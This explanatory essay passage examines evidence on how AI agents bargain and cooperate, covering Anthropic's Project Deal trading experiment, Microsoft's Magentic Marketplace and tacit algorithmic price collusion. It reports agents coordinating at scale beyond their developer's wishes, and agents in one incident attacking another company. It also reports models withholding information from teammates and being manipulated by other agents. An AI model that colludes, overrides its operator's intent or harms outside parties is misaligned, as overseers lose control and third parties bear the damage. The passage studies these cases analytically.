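Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, which gives some indirect evidence of missed deals, although people exchanged goods from only one run. The agents made 782 deals in total, and 161 items sold in at least two runs. If no item sold twice in the same run, those 161 items account for at most 644 deals, so at least 138 other items sold in only one run. The agents may therefore have missed possible deals on some of these items in the other runs. But a buyer might have spent the money on something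 else, or the one sale might have been a mistake, so we can't tell how often an item went unsold because bargaining failed.

In two of the runs, Anthropic randomly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku. Opus also sold the same item for about $2.70 more than Haiku did, and bought the same item for about $2.50 less. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

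The lower prices do not show that Haiku cooperated less, because the buyer gained whatever the seller lost. Haiku's smaller number of deals might show this, but Opus agents could also have reached the best offers first.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on its price, after accounting for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked. In the prisoner's dilemma programs, by contrast, a single word in the instructions could greatly reduce both sides' earnings. One reason for the difference may be that the participants were colleagues trading cheap items, with a median price of $12. Companies with more at stake might give their agents much harsher instructions.

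Project Deal shows that language models can trade successfully for people in a friendly setting. It does not show whether they trade better or worse than those people would, because Anthropic did not run a market in which the same employees haggled for themselves. Such a market might have produced fewer deals, because people have less time than their agents, or more, because people know better than their agents what they want.

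Microsoft created *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, to study agents that buy for customers and sell for businesses, in preparation for real markets. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft built a fake online marketplace*, the sellers' agents could easily influence the customers' agents, and agents slowed down when they had too many choices. DIGIT, a news site, quotes Microsoft's researchers as finding that some models were easier to manipulate than others. A high number of deals in such a market would therefore not be enough to show that the agents had cooperated.

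### Which cases come to light

Sometimes agents cooperate far more than their developer wants. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in an incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents in an evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined a common effort. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* gives the same figures. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the agents described themselves as making sacrifices for the group.

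This is good evidence that agents from one developer can coordinate on a large scale, even though copies of OpenAI's older o3 often withheld information from their own teammates. But it doesn't show how often such agents coordinate. The public learned about these agents because they attacked another company, Hugging Face. If they had failed to coordinate, there would probably have been no independent investigation.

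We can't estimate how often automated systems cooperate by counting the known cases. Economists study pricing software partly because its makers promise higher profits, and companies would soon stop using a program that started a ruinous price war. Successful collusion can also stay hidden. Clark and Ershov point out that competition authorities have mostly looked for explicit communication between companies, which algorithms don't need in order to collude tacitly.

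Missed deals are even harder to count, because a record of talks that ended without a sale does not show whether any price would have suited both sides. The same is true when people haggle on a marketplace. Anthropic asked its employees what they would pay or accept, so researchers could use a similar trial to estimate how many good deals the agents missed.

Most of these cases also involve similar systems. All the agents in Project Deal were versions of Claude, and all the agents that METR investigated belonged to OpenAI. The flash crash involved programs from many firms, but the programs were not negotiating with each other. None of these cases shows how well language models from different developers bargain when their owners want different things. The petrol stations might offer a partial test if researchers knew which of them used the same software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition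 authorities carry out a census to find out.
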